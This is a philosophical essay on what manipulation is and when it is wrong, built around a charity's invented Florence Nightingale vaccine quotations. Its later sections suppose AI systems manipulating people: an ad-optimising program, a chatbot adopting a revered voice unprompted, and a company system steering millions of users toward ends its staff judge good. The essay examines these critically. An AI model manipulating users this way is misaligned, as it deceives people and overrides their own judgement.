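Moti Gorin rejects the view that manipulation always undermines people's reasoning. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), he describes a candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious voters. The tactic depends on the voters' ability to reason, because they have to infer from the quotations that he shares their values. The charity would resemble this candidate if its staff thought a Victorian nurse's opinion on influenza vaccines was worthless but knew that many nurses would follow it.

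Gorin also argues that people can manipulate others by giving them good reasons. Suppose I plan to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, I spend those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, but then I have to leave the country and never tell the lie. If you later read about the plan in my journal, you could reasonably conclude that I had been manipulating you, although everything I said was true and useful. A charity could do the same by posting genuine Nightingale quotations on social media for two months so that followers will believe an invented one. The sample speech is a smaller example if its writer put the accurate sentence about Scutari first to make the advice about influenza more believable.

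Another definition, from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2018), is that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. One of Gorin's examples fits this definition well. A doctor wants a patient to refuse a treatment that 90% of patients survive, so he tells her that 10% do not survive it. The figure is true, but she has no idea that she refused because of how he worded it.

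The usual counterexamples to the claim that manipulation must be hidden are tactics that everybody can see. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, imagines a mother who disapproves of her daughter's decision, reminds her how hard it was to bring her up, and asks how she can treat her own mother like this. The decision is trivial and none of the mother's business. The daughter sees what is happening and gives in anyway. According to a note in Werner's *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024), Susser and his colleagues would classify open influence as either persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons, or coercion. Cohen, replying to another philosopher, argues against calling it coercion. Coercion normally excuses people, so if open seduction were coercion, an adulterer could escape all blame by proving that somebody had openly seduced him.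 It is more plausible to call the mother's tactic persuasion, but that stretches the word a long way.

### Trickery, mistakes and pressure

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Noggle defined manipulation as "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate" the norms that govern them. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the matter at hand, desires should fit what a person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. The model manipulator is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who leads Othello into false beliefs about his wife and then into a murderous jealousy that the facts do not justify.

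People often disagree about which emotions are appropriate and which facts are relevant, so Noggle judges manipulation by the influencer's own standards. Just as a liar asserts what he thinks is false, a manipulator tries to move someone away from what he himself thinks is ideal for that person. An advantage of this standard is that people can always tell whether they are manipulating someone by examining their own intentions.

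Micha Werner argues that Noggle's definition gives the wrong results when the influencer has terrible standards. He imagines a man named Egon who sincerely believes that the ideal state for other people is whatever serves Egon. Egon never leads anyone astray by his own standards, so the definition implies that he can't manipulate anybody, however he treats them. Werner also describes a racist headmaster who thinks a pupil from an oppressed group should stay uneducated, but who helps her one day out of professional habit. The definition implies that the headmaster manipulates her by helping, because he moves her away from what he considers ideal.

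Both errors could occur in the charity's case. If its director believes that nurses ought to hold whatever beliefs will get them vaccinated, true or not, then under the definition he could print the invented quotation without manipulating anyone. He would come closer to manipulation if he absent-mindedly added an honest label, because by his standards the label makes the nurses' beliefs worse. The definition therefore needs some check on the influencer's standards, although Werner doubts that purely objective standards exist for every emotion.

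Defining manipulation as trickery also leaves out pressure. Teenagers can urge a friend to smoke, or a child can nag for a new phone, without tricking anyone. Some philosophers therefore treat pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation. In an example by Faden, Beauchamp and King, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Not all manipulation involves much pressure, since Iago puts hardly any on Othello, and most philosophers who hold this view claim only that pressure is one kind of manipulation.

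Noggle later tried to explain trickery and pressure with a single theory. The summary of his book *Manipulation* (2025) defines manipulation as influence that "operates by introducing a mistake" into the target's mental states or processes. Othello's mistake is a false belief. A parent who gives in to nagging acts against her own better judgement, a different mistake that philosophers call akrasia. Noggle had already argued in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts in this way. He defends the theory again in an article listed in the Journal of Practical Ethics' *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026).

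Sometimes a person seems to be manipulated without making any mistake, as in an example that Cohen takes from Anne Barnhill. You and your partner are discussing a camping trip that you don't want to go on, and your partner calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and you decide, correctly, that going is now better than disappointing them. Noggle could reply that your partner changed your situation rather than your mind, but the two are hard to separate when the change in your situation is that your children now hope to go.

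### Not caring whether people see the reasons

Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, defines manipulation by what the influencer fails to care about. In his terms, a method "reveals reasons" if it makes people likelier to recognise the reasons they have and act on them. Emotional methods can do this as well as arguments. Klenk sets two conditions, and an influencer who fails either is manipulating:

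- If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
- The chosen method would in fact reveal reasons to the target.

This account deals well with Gorin's cases. Klenk describes a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it and only wants to be elected. Her arguments reveal reasons, but she would have dropped them for anything that won more votes. The account also explains why a cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it might be manipulating them. He wants them to eat better and doesn't want them to reason badly, but he chose the method because it works.

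Klenk's definition has some odd consequences. Two companies could put up identical, accurate posters about a medicine, though one of them would have printed a misleading poster if that had sold more. Only that company fails Klenk's first condition, even though readers of both posters learn the same facts. Read literally, the second condition also counts a conscientious teacher as manipulative if their explanation is too muddled to help anyone. Klenk says elsewhere that someone who cares about the process does not seem manipulative, so it is fairer to judge the charity by whether it cares about the process.

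### Verdicts on the four versions

The table is based on the assumptions that the charity publishes everything except the classroom speech, that it removed the label from the post knowing readers would think Nightingale wrote the words, and that everyone who sees the labelled campaign reads and understands the label.

| Manipulation as | Classroom speech | Labelled campaign | Unlabelled post | Invented quotation |
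|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing deliberation altogether | No | No | No | No |
| Any non-rational influence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden influence | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Trickery, by the influencer's standards | No | Depends on the charity's aim | Yes | Yes |
| Inducing a mistake | No | Yes, if the voice gets too much weight | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure | No | Hardly | Hardly | Yes, through guilt |
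| Indifference to revealing reasons | No | Depends on why the charity chose the voice | Yes | Yes |

The classroom column applies when the teacher wants pupils to understand how Nightingale wrote and thought. If the teacher is using the lesson to persuade them to get vaccinated, it is a labelled campaign, and the pupils can't leave.

The post counts as hidden influence because readers know that it urges vaccination but don't know that a charity is behind it. A quick search would show that Nightingale died before influenza vaccines existed, but people seldom look up things they have no reason to doubt. If a fact stopped being hidden whenever a search could reveal it, hardly any false attribution online would count as hidden influence. The leaflet is harder to expose because it mentions only "vaccination", which did exist in her lifetime.

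Only the leaflet puts much pressure on its readers. Locke noticed that people are reluctant to contradict a revered name, but a nurse can scroll past the post without consequence. The leaflet accuses her of bringing the enemy into the ward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if what they want to do is seriously wrong, so the charity could argue that a nurse who refuses vaccination ought to feel some guilt. That would defend the accusation, which the charity could make in its own name, but it would not justify making nurses feel that Florence Nightingale was ashamed of them.

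### A true claim under a false name

The charity's best defence of the post comes from Noggle's 1996 paper. He holds that sincere persuaders do not manipulate, even when they appeal to emotion. Describing starving children vividly, so that a listener gives their suffering its proper importance, is moral persuasion. An advertiser doesn't manipulate anyone if he believes his own advertisement, just as a person who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying. The charity sincerely and correctly believes that vaccination protects patients.

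But the post makes readers believe both that they should have the vaccine and that Nightingale told them so. The charity believes only the first, so by its own standards it is trying to give readers a false belief about who is advising them.

The charity might answer that its readers are better off overall because they come away with one important truth and only one small falsehood. A note in Noggle's paper gives this some support, since it says that manipulators try to make people fall further short of the ideals than they already do. Perhaps a gain in one belief can make up for a loss in another. However, Noggle also wants every lie to count as manipulation, and letting gains offset losses would exempt any lie that taught people something more valuable than it concealed. So he has to judge each belief separately, and the post is manipulative.

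Gorin objects that Noggle overlooks paternalistic manipulation, in which the manipulator thinks the target has good reason to do what the manipulator wants. The objection is fair in the cafeteria case, where the manager need not want anyone to make an error. It does not apply to the post if the charity removed the label to make the speech more convincing. The charity then needs readers to be mistaken about the author, because that mistake is what makes the speech more convincing, even though the charity approves of the result.

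A staff member who sincerely thinks Nightingale would have agreed with every word is less cynical, but she is still telling readers in the post that Nightingale gave the advice, which she knows is false.

Someone who shares the post because she thinks it is genuine is sincere, so she isn't lying, and on the 1996 definition she isn't manipulating her friends. On the definition in Noggle's later book the result is less clear, since her influence still works through a mistake, whatever she intends. It would be strange to accuse her of anything worse than carelessness. The serious charge is against whoever removed the label. A stranger who cropped the poster to fit the screen may not have meant to deceive anyone. The philosopher Marcia Baron would still allow the charge if the stranger wanted people to get vaccinated and was reckless about how, because she thinks manipulation requires only the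 aim of getting people to do what one wants and recklessness about the means.

### A familiar voice with an honest label

The labelled campaign raises the opposite problem. Even if every reader understands from the label that the charity wrote the speech and that nobody can say what Nightingale would have thought of influenza vaccines, her voice may still move them more than the reasons justify.

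Cohen's examples show that honesty does not rule out manipulation. He thinks advertisements often manipulate people even though they are openly advertisements. He also counts it as manipulation when doctors prescribe placebos and tell patients what they are, and evidence is accumulating that these placebos still work. Nightingale's portrait might similarly affect nurses who know why it is there.

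Noggle has a closer example. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food. Gretel already knows what he wants, so his sulking gives her no false belief about that, but it leads her to give his preference more weight than he knows it deserves. The charity would be doing the same if it wanted nurses to give any weight to Nightingale's supposed opinion, because the charity made that opinion up and so thinks it deserves none.

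But the voice could instead be directing attention to the danger to patients, which nurses may think too little about at the end of a long shift. A speech about carrying sickness to the bedside could remind them of it. If the poster works this way, it resembles the vivid description of starving children and is not manipulative on Noggle's 1996 definition.

The experiment proposed earlier could help separate the two effects. Suppose that each group has 1,000 people, and that 500 book a vaccination after reading the charity's version, 530 after Nurse Brown's and 570 after the labelled Nightingale's. If these differences are real, a vivid character accounts for the first 30 extra bookings and Nightingale for the other 40. Even those 40 people may have read to the end only because they recognised her portrait. The charity could ask people afterwards why they booked. Anyone who mentions their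 patients has probably responded to a reason, while anyone who says only that Nightingale would have wanted it has relied on an opinion she never held. People are not always good at explaining their own decisions, so the answers would be suggestive at best.

Under Klenk's definition, whether the speech is manipulation depends on the charity's motive, specifically whether it cares that nurses see the reasons for vaccination. If it would have used a picture of a kitten to get the same number of bookings, it does not. The charity would show that it cares if it tested the poster, found that readers could not name a single reason for vaccination, and withdrew it despite good results. The sample speech could fail such a test because it offers no evidence about the vaccine.

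### Lying, deceiving and manipulating

Noggle describes a lie as an assertion that the speaker does not believe, made with the intention that somebody will believe it. The invented quotation is a clear example, since the charity used quotation marks and Nightingale's name to assert that she said these words. Philosophers disagree about whether a lie must also be false. If a historian found a letter about smallpox in which Nightingale had written the leaflet's exact sentence, the charity would still have lied on Noggle's view. Others would say that it tried to lie and accidentally told the truth.

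Deception is broader because it doesn't require an assertion. The post never states that Nightingale wrote the text, but a first-person speech under her portrait leads people to think so. The charity might say that it merely left out the fact that the speech was invented. Cohen accepts that withholding information often just keeps people in the dark, but quotes Thomas Carson's view that it can become deception when there is "a clear expectation" that someone will provide the information. Readers do expect to be told when a speech under a real person's portrait is invented. Even a genuine quotation can deceive, as when the charity prints Nightingale's words about doing the sick no harm above a paragraph on influenza vaccines.

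Manipulation overlaps with deception, but Cohen argues that each can occur without the other. The daughter who sees through her mother's guilt trip is not deceived, and the labelled campaign might manipulate nurses without deceiving them. So even if the charity shows that it didn't lie, it may still have to answer a charge of manipulation.

Klenk compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. The sample speech may contain some, because if the charity published the model's line about sickness on a nurse's hands without checking it, the charity was neither lying nor sincerely reporting Nightingale's views.

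### When nobody intended to manipulate

A language model may have no settled beliefs or intentions, which is a problem for any definition of manipulation that depends on them. Noggle's 1996 account requires us to know what the influencer considers ideal for the target. If a model's answer to that question changes with the wording, it may have no stable view of what is ideal for the target.

Kate Manne describes a woman named Joan who gives extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks neglect her. The gifts seem designed to make them feel guilty, but Joan doesn't consciously intend this. If Manne is right that Joan is manipulative, a person can manipulate others without consciously intending to. That doesn't show that a system without any mind could manipulate people, because Joan may have an unconscious motive.

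The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a program that tries out different content on users and keeps whatever best produces some behaviour. The charity could easily do something similar by asking a model for fifty Nightingale advertisements, showing them all to hospital staff, and automatically spending its budget on the one that gets the most bookings. If that advertisement contained an invented quotation with no label, it would mislead nurses as much as if someone at the charity had chosen to deceive them, even though nobody had.

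Philosophers have suggested several ways to describe such a case:

- The program manipulates people, because manipulation requires no state of mind.
- It does not manipulate them, because manipulation requires an intention.
- It manipulates them in a looser sense, or has an influence that resembles manipulation.
- It manipulates them because it operates without any concern for how its influence works, as on Klenk's account.
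- It is manipulative because its designer took too little care to prevent this.

The fourth suggestion needs some limit, because it would also cover a thermostat, which has no concern for anyone's reasons. It is more plausible when applied to systems that select among ways of influencing people. The fifth is the most useful for assigning blame, because it identifies someone who could have acted differently. The charity could have excluded false attributions before the test began, and it is responsible for not doing so whether or not the program manipulated anyone.

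In the four versions of the Nightingale speech, the charge of manipulation applies mainly to the publisher, who decides whether the text keeps its label. The model's developer bears more of the responsibility when someone openly asks for an invented quotation. If a chatbot adopts Nightingale's voice unprompted, only the developer can be held responsible, and it has to explain why the system used her voice to persuade people.

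### Where the definition makes a difference

The classroom speech is not manipulation under any of the definitions. The invented quotation is manipulation under all of them except the strict one, which requires an influence to bypass deliberation altogether and would exclude nearly everything people call manipulation. The unlabelled post is almost as clear a case of manipulation when the charity knows what readers will believe. It does not meet the pressure definition, but pressure is only one kind of manipulation, so its absence does little to clear the charity.

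Whether the labelled campaign is manipulation depends partly on the definition. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden will probably approve of the campaign, while someone who counts every non-rational influence will not. On the other definitions, the answer depends on facts about the campaign, such as what the charity was trying to achieve and whether nurses responded to the danger to patients or to Nightingale's name. Barnhill suggests that in practical cases, agreeing on a definition is often less important than identifying the feature that prompted the charge and asking whether it is a problem. Here, that feature is the weight nurses give to an opinion Nightingale never held. The charity could reduce that weight by including the evidence for vaccination in the speech, so that nurses have something better than her name to rely on.

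## Autonomy and the case for persuading people for their own good

Even if the charity admits that its unlabelled post manipulates nurses, it can still argue that publishing it was right because a good enough end might excuse the method, as Plato thought it excused his rulers' lies. This defence is partly paternalistic, because the charity would be interfering with the nurses' judgement for their own good as well as their patients'.

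### The benevolent argument

The charity could set out its case like this:

1. The goal is good: fewer nurses and patients will catch flu.
2. The claim is true: vaccination lowers the risk.
3. A respected voice persuades some people whom plain reasons leave unmoved.
4. No less objectionable method works as well.
5. So the charity may publish the speech.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. A surgeon may not take a kidney from an unwilling donor, even if the goal is good and nothing else would save the patient. The charity also has to claim that the benefit outweighs whatever is wrong with its method.

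Hardly anyone disputes the goal of helping others, but people object to some kinds of influence even when they benefit from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if manipulation were wrong only because it harms its target, manipulation that helps the target could never be wrong, which most people find implausible.

Vaccination does lower the risk of flu, but the post also makes readers believe a false claim about Nightingale. Even the true claim can mislead if the charity leaves out relevant facts. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2025) describes a persuader who believes a thesis, has good grounds for it, and knows of other accurate information that the listener might want to hear. The charity is in this position, because a flu vaccine prevents perhaps half of the illnesses it targets in a typical year and far fewer in a bad one. If the charity omits this because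 it might put nurses off, it is deciding for them how much protection is worth a sore arm.

No experiment has yet shown that adding a revered name to an argument persuades people who have resisted the same argument without it. The charity also assumes that these nurses only need encouragement. Some may work nights and never be free when the clinic is open, and others may have felt ill for two days after last year's injection. A speech by Nightingale would not help the first group, and the second group needs an answer about side effects.

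The claim that nothing less objectionable works as well is the hardest to defend. In the imaginary trial described earlier, the labelled Nightingale speech produced 70 more bookings per 1,000 nurses than the charity's own text. Suppose the unlabelled post would have produced 80 more, so that the deception gained only ten bookings over the labelled speech. If news of the deception later put 11 of those nurses off a vaccine they would otherwise have had, the charity would have lost more bookings than it gained by deceiving them.

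The hospital could also use methods that involve no speech, such as sending a vaccinator round the wards at night or requiring vaccination for work with frail patients. A requirement restricts a nurse's choice more than a post does, but she knows who imposed it and can challenge it. People will disagree about which is worse, so the charity can't assume that a false quotation is the milder option.

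### When lives are at stake

The benevolent argument is strongest in a more extreme case. A deadly strain of flu reaches an isolated hospital. A vaccine that prevents almost all deaths has arrived, but 100 members of staff have refused it because of a rumour, and doctors expect five of them to die as a result. Two days of honest explanation have changed nobody's mind. The staff all revere the hospital's founding matron, who died ten years ago, and an AI-generated recording in her voice would persuade 80 of them to take the vaccine, saving about four lives.

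Someone who extended Kant's absolute ban on lying to manipulation would refuse to play the recording. Most people would probably play it, and it is hard to argue that four colleagues should die to spare 80 people a false belief. If playing it is right, manipulation is sometimes permissible.

Philosophers describe two remaining possibilities. If manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, it always counts against an act, although other considerations can outweigh it. If it is only *prima facie* wrong, it is presumed wrong, but some circumstances cancel that presumption completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing the location of a bomb. On the first view, he should still prefer an honest method if one would work, while on the second he may have no moral reason to look for one.

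*Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024) discusses a negotiator who gets a terrorist holding hostages to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. Nobody owes the terrorist an apology afterwards, and Parmer suggests that this is because he forfeited his claim to better treatment. The hospital staff did not forfeit theirs by believing a rumour, so whoever plays the recording should tell them the truth once the danger has passed, and should expect some of them to be angry.

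The example also stipulates facts that real persuaders seldom know, such as that honest explanation has failed for good and that nobody will recognise the fake. If the staff did recognise it, the people spreading the rumour would have proof that the doctors lie. The person who wants to persuade is also usually the one who judges whether the emergency is serious enough. The example gives very little support to the charity's leaflet, because the charity is working in an ordinary winter and has months to explain the vaccine.

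### Two versions of the autonomy objection

Critics of the charity can set out their argument in the same way:

1. Adults are entitled to form beliefs and make choices by their own judgement.
2. By inventing a speech for a revered figure, the charity interferes with that judgement.
3. Benefiting people does not entitle anyone to interfere with their judgement without their consent.
4. So the charity may not publish the speech, however much good it does.

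The hospital emergency suggests that "however much good it does" is too strong. The critics can make the weaker claim that the interference is a serious wrong that only a large benefit could outweigh, which is still enough to condemn the leaflet. Their argument also applies only where there is interference. The classroom speech involves none, and it is doubtful whether the labelled campaign does, since its readers know who wrote the words.

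In *Evaluating Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) gives two reasons for objecting to manipulation, and he applies them equally to lies and paternalistic coercion. The Kantian reason is that all three deprive people of agency and insult their dignity. The welfarist reason is that they replace the choices of the people affected with those of outsiders, who probably know less about what those people need.

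The charity may be disrespecting the nurse even if it wants the same thing she wants, to keep her and her patients well. The philosopher Massimo Renzo, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that someone who manipulates you towards your own goal makes your happiness his end but doesn't treat you as free to choose whether and how to pursue it: "I am still imposing my end on you." A nurse who wants to protect her patients might prefer to wear a mask, or to swap shifts when she has a cough, but the charity has decided that she will do it by vaccination.

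The welfarist objection depends on what the nurse and the charity each know. Unlike the charity, the nurse knows whether an earlier vaccine made her ill and how two days in bed would affect her. The charity knows more about influenza, but it can share that knowledge so that she has both kinds of information when she decides. An invented quotation gives her no information about influenza.

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), Sunstein connects this objection to John Stuart Mill's Harm Principle, which allows society to restrict people's conduct only to prevent harm to others. He argues that people know their own interests and should be free to act on that knowledge without being manipulated. On this reasoning, the welfarist objection is weaker against a campaign to protect patients than against one to protect smokers from themselves, since a nurse has no special knowledge of what is good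 for a patient. Sunstein also says that, for a welfarist, the norm against manipulation is a kind of rule of thumb. A welfarist could therefore accept the recording of the matron as an exception, while a Kantian who accepts it has to admit that it wronged the staff in order to save them.

Chipp-Miller and Davia (2026) argue in *Expressive Action, Meaning, and a New Threat to Deliberative Autonomy* that many actions express something because of the reasons behind them, and that well-meaning interventions can take away people's opportunities for such expression. A nurse who gets vaccinated out of concern for her patients shows how she sees her work. If she does it because she thinks Florence Nightingale would be ashamed of her if she refused, her patients are just as safe, but she has acted out of shame and the act expresses something else. This is a smaller worry than deception, but it also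 applies to the labelled campaign if Nightingale's name replaces concern for patients as the nurse's reason.

### Doubts about autonomy

The philosopher Sarah Buss thinks the wrongness of manipulation has little to do with autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that a manipulator doesn't take away the target's choice and usually depends on the target making one. Buss also denies that an autonomous person would rationally reject all manipulation and deception, because people use them constantly and often harmlessly. Her main example is romantic love, where people courting each other rarely present the plain facts about themselves.

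Defenders of autonomy reply that false beliefs make people worse at achieving the ends they have chosen for themselves. This objection works against a fraudster but less well against the charity, because a nurse who believes the leaflet and has the vaccine may achieve her own end better. Her capacity to choose is intact, but the charity has ignored her standing to decide on accurate information, which she has even if she would have made the same decision. Buss's example of courtship doesn't remove that standing. Two people on a date expect some display from each other and are both free to join in, whereas readers of a quotation expect it to be genuine.

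Sophie Gibert criticises a different part of the objection in "The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation", whose opening appears in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023). Most philosophers hold what she calls the Reasoning View, that manipulation is wrong because it impairs, circumvents or non-rationally influences a person's practical reasoning. Gibert rejects this in favour of the Reductive View, that manipulation is wrong when it infringes some other right against interference, and that nothing further is wrong with it.

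Parmer sets out several of Gibert's counterexamples. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the sweaters will seem cheap. A lawyer chooses an expert witness who is charismatic and a family man. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, and the opponent takes a reckless shot. In each case somebody reasons worse because of the influence, but Gibert's intuition is that nobody is wronged.

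Parmer doubts that these tactics are as innocent as Gibert thinks, since people already argue about what lawyers and negotiators may do. Even if the tactics are innocent, Parmer argues, this could be because games and trials have competitive conventions that serve goods the participants share. Manipulation could then still be wrong by default, with an exemption for people taking part in such a practice. The exemption would not cover nurses reading a hospital noticeboard, because they have not joined a contest.

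Another of the examples is closer to the charity's post. Molly and her friend Sue both like Tom, who is not tall. Molly tells Tom truthfully that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert argues that this wrongs Tom because he has a right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert assumes this right without a general theory of which rights people have. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025), Sunstein goes further than either of them and proposes a moral right against manipulation itself. He is more cautious about a legal right, because a law might be too vague or too broad.

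The dispute does not change how we should judge the post or the leaflet, which mislead readers about what Nightingale said and so infringe the right that Gibert accepts. It does matter for the labelled campaign. If Gibert is correct, a critic has to name a right that the campaign infringes, and it is hard to think of one when readers have understood the label. If Parmer is correct and the campaign manipulates people, the charity needs an excuse even though it misled nobody.

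Shlomo Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, rejects the presumption against manipulation. He argues that manipulation has no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, that is present in every case. He also argues that it isn't inherently bad, because it acts as a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other where rational persuasion would fail or backfire. A ward sister who flatters a nervous trainee about to give her first injection is arguably manipulating her, but few people would want her to stop.

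Noggle replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the word "manipulation" is loose enough for Cohen to use it this broadly. But people who call something manipulation usually mean to criticise it, and a neutral definition doesn't capture that. Even if everyone adopted one, he adds, philosophers would still have to explain what makes the bad cases bad. It is easy to explain what makes the leaflet bad, because deception is on Cohen's own list. Cohen's account helps the charity only with the labelled campaign, where the charity can say that using a familiar face to start an awkward conversation is ordinary social tact.

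### Defaults and false statements

Sunstein is better known for defending nudges, the term he and the economist Richard Thaler popularized for subtle, non-coercive influences that get people to make better choices. A hospital could nudge its staff by giving every nurse a vaccination appointment that she is free to cancel. If the charity can show that its invented quotation is just another nudge, it can defend the quotation with the arguments that support the appointment.

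Both leave the nurse free to refuse, and both may work for reasons unconnected with the merits of the vaccine. In *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1* (2025), Sunstein argues that it is pointless to object to nudging in general because nobody can avoid it. The hospital has to either book appointments that staff can cancel or leave staff to ask for one. He accepts that people can reasonably object to particular nudges.

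But the charity doesn't have to print a quotation from Florence Nightingale. It can leave the space blank, so it can't defend the quotation by saying that some influence was unavoidable. That defence would be weak even if it were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train, where passengers are bound to bump into each other, who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. He is still to blame, even though some bumping was inevitable.

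A nurse can also resist the appointment more easily than the quotation, because she knows she has it and can cancel it with one phone call. To resist the quotation, she first has to discover that it is false, and the charity is relying on her not to.

An invented quotation is better compared with a nudge that consists of information. British tax officials once wrote to late payers that nine out of ten people paid on time, and more of them paid. The letter was a nudge because the figure was true. If the real figure had been six out of ten, the same letter would have been a lie, however useful the revenue. An invented quotation resembles that false letter. Sunstein shows no wish to defend such things as nudges, and in his 2025 *Epilogue* he writes that deepfakes are often manipulative.

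### A smoker asks for Marcus Aurelius

Consent can change the verdict completely. Suppose a smoker who has tried to give up three times asks an AI system to urge them to quit in the voice of Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. The system invents this:

> You say you will stop when life is calmer, but it will not be calmer. You do not even enjoy most of your cigarettes; you light one because the last has gone out. Are you letting a dried leaf control you?

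Marcus never saw tobacco, which reached Europe more than thirteen centuries after his death. The speech is meant to use his revered name to get past the smoker's excuses. Yet it is hard to see how it wrongs anyone who hears it. The smoker chose the goal, the method and the voice, knows that a machine wrote the words, and can end the session at any time.

The Stoics recommended something similar. In a letter, Seneca advises a friend to choose a good man and live as if he were always watching. He suggests Cato, or the gentler Laelius for anyone who finds Cato too severe. Cicero had used both men as speakers. Marcus's *Meditations* consist largely of orders to himself. A person who borrows a stern voice to strengthen a decision they have already made is using their own judgement, so it would be paternalistic for an outsider to stop them.

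Suppose somebody sends the same speech to 10,000 strangers. Some of them don't smoke, and others know the risks and have decided to carry on smoking. One may have a few weeks to live and enjoy little besides smoking. Readers who don't know where the speech came from may think Marcus wrote it, at least until they reach the mention of the leaf. The sender hasn't settled any of the questions that the smoker settled by asking for the speech, and knows far less about each reader than the smoker knew about themselves.

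A request from a relative falls between these cases. If a wife sends the speech to her husband and tells him a chatbot wrote it at her request, she hasn't misled him, but he didn't ask for it. Whether she has done wrong depends on what they tolerate from each other. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan observes that autonomy is less central in small personal relationships, although it still sets important limits there. A husband may shrug off, or even welcome, a lecture he would resent from his employer or a company.

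The smoker consented only to a lecture, which doesn't allow the system to invent a statistic about lung cancer or to bring Marcus back when they ask for a recipe. It is harder to know what to do when the smoker withdraws consent. Suppose they say on Monday, "If I beg you to drop this on Friday, don't," and then do beg on Friday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a woman who has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away seems to support her autonomy more than he undermines it, though it would be better if he could help her without manipulating her. The system can help the smoker without manipulation by no longer speaking as Marcus, reminding them in its own voice what they asked for on Monday, and letting them decide.

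### Announcing the method

One test is whether the persuader could announce the method and still use it. Thaler and Sunstein hold governments to a similar standard. They argue that a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. The table applies the test to the charity and the hospital.

| Method | Honest announcement | Would it still work? |
|---|---|---|
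| Automatic appointment | "We booked you in because people tend to keep appointments they already have. Ring to cancel." | Probably |
| Labelled campaign | "We wrote this speech ourselves and used Nightingale because people stop for her face." | To some extent |
| Unlabelled post | "We removed the label because you will trust the speech more if you think she wrote it." | No |
| Invented quotation | "Nightingale never said this." | No |

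The test is useful because the charity can apply it before publishing, without settling any philosophical dispute about manipulation. If the staff who planned the post would be embarrassed to read its announcement aloud, they already know something is wrong with the post.

A persuader can cheat the test by making the announcement vague. The charity might declare on its website that "some of our materials use creative attribution" and still mislead everyone who reads only the leaflet. The test works only if the announcement reaches the people being persuaded and tells them which words are invented.

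Even then, the test can rule out innocent acts and allow wrong ones. Someone planning a surprise party could not announce it and still surprise the guest. A mother can announce that she is about to make her daughter feel guilty and still succeed, and a shameless government will defend almost anything in public. The recording of the dead matron fails the test during the emergency, but a fairer question is whether the doctors would be willing to explain themselves to the staff a month later, and they might well be.

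### When one system speaks to millions

So far the persuader has been a charity with one cause. A company whose AI system talks to millions of people could do the same thing on its own initiative, for whatever ends its staff consider good for other people or for society. It might begin with vaccination and smoking, where most doctors agree. It would soon have to decide whether the system should also urge people to have children, eat less meat, forgive a parent or vote, and good people disagree about all of these.

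If the system urges ten million people to do something that is good for 95% of them, it pushes 500,000 people the wrong way. A thousand charities that each addressed 10,000 people with the same accuracy would mislead just as many. But the charities would sometimes disagree, so a person who got bad advice from one might get better advice from another, and the public could see whose advice tended to be wrong. If one company makes the same mistake everywhere at once, people have less to compare its advice with.

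A large system can also choose a different revered figure for each listener, such as Nightingale for a nurse, Marcus for a reader of philosophy, or a saint for a believer. Historians can challenge a poster because everybody sees the same one. Webster's correspondent could ask him about the Adams speech because it was in print. But nobody else reads a private message, so people who would recognize an invented opinion in it may never see it.

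Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* raises a related worry about Sunstein's "Choice Engines", AI tools that would help people make decisions. Sunstein recognises the dangers of manipulation and self-interested designers, and wants regulation. The essay argues that even his liberal version steers people towards choices they would not have made on their own, and that letting them opt out doesn't solve this. It also objects that he turns Mill into an "information theorist" who thinks people should choose for themselves because they know their own circumstances best.

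That complaint exposes a weakness in the welfarist objection to manipulation. If the case for freedom of choice rests only on people knowing themselves better than outsiders do, it weakens as systems gather more information about them. A chatbot that has talked to a smoker every day for three years may have more information about the smoker's habits than their doctor has, and perhaps more than the smoker has noticed. The Kantian objection doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on outsiders knowing less.

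The company has the advantage of being easier to watch than a thousand charities, since it can publish its list of approved ends, and journalists and regulators can test whether the system keeps to it. But publishing the list would not give the company authority over its users' goals. Openness would not make the method acceptable either. If the company announced that its system sometimes speaks as a respected figure to change people's minds when it judges this to be good for them, users would have reason to distrust every voice the system adopted, including the Marcus Aurelius that the smoker had found helpful.

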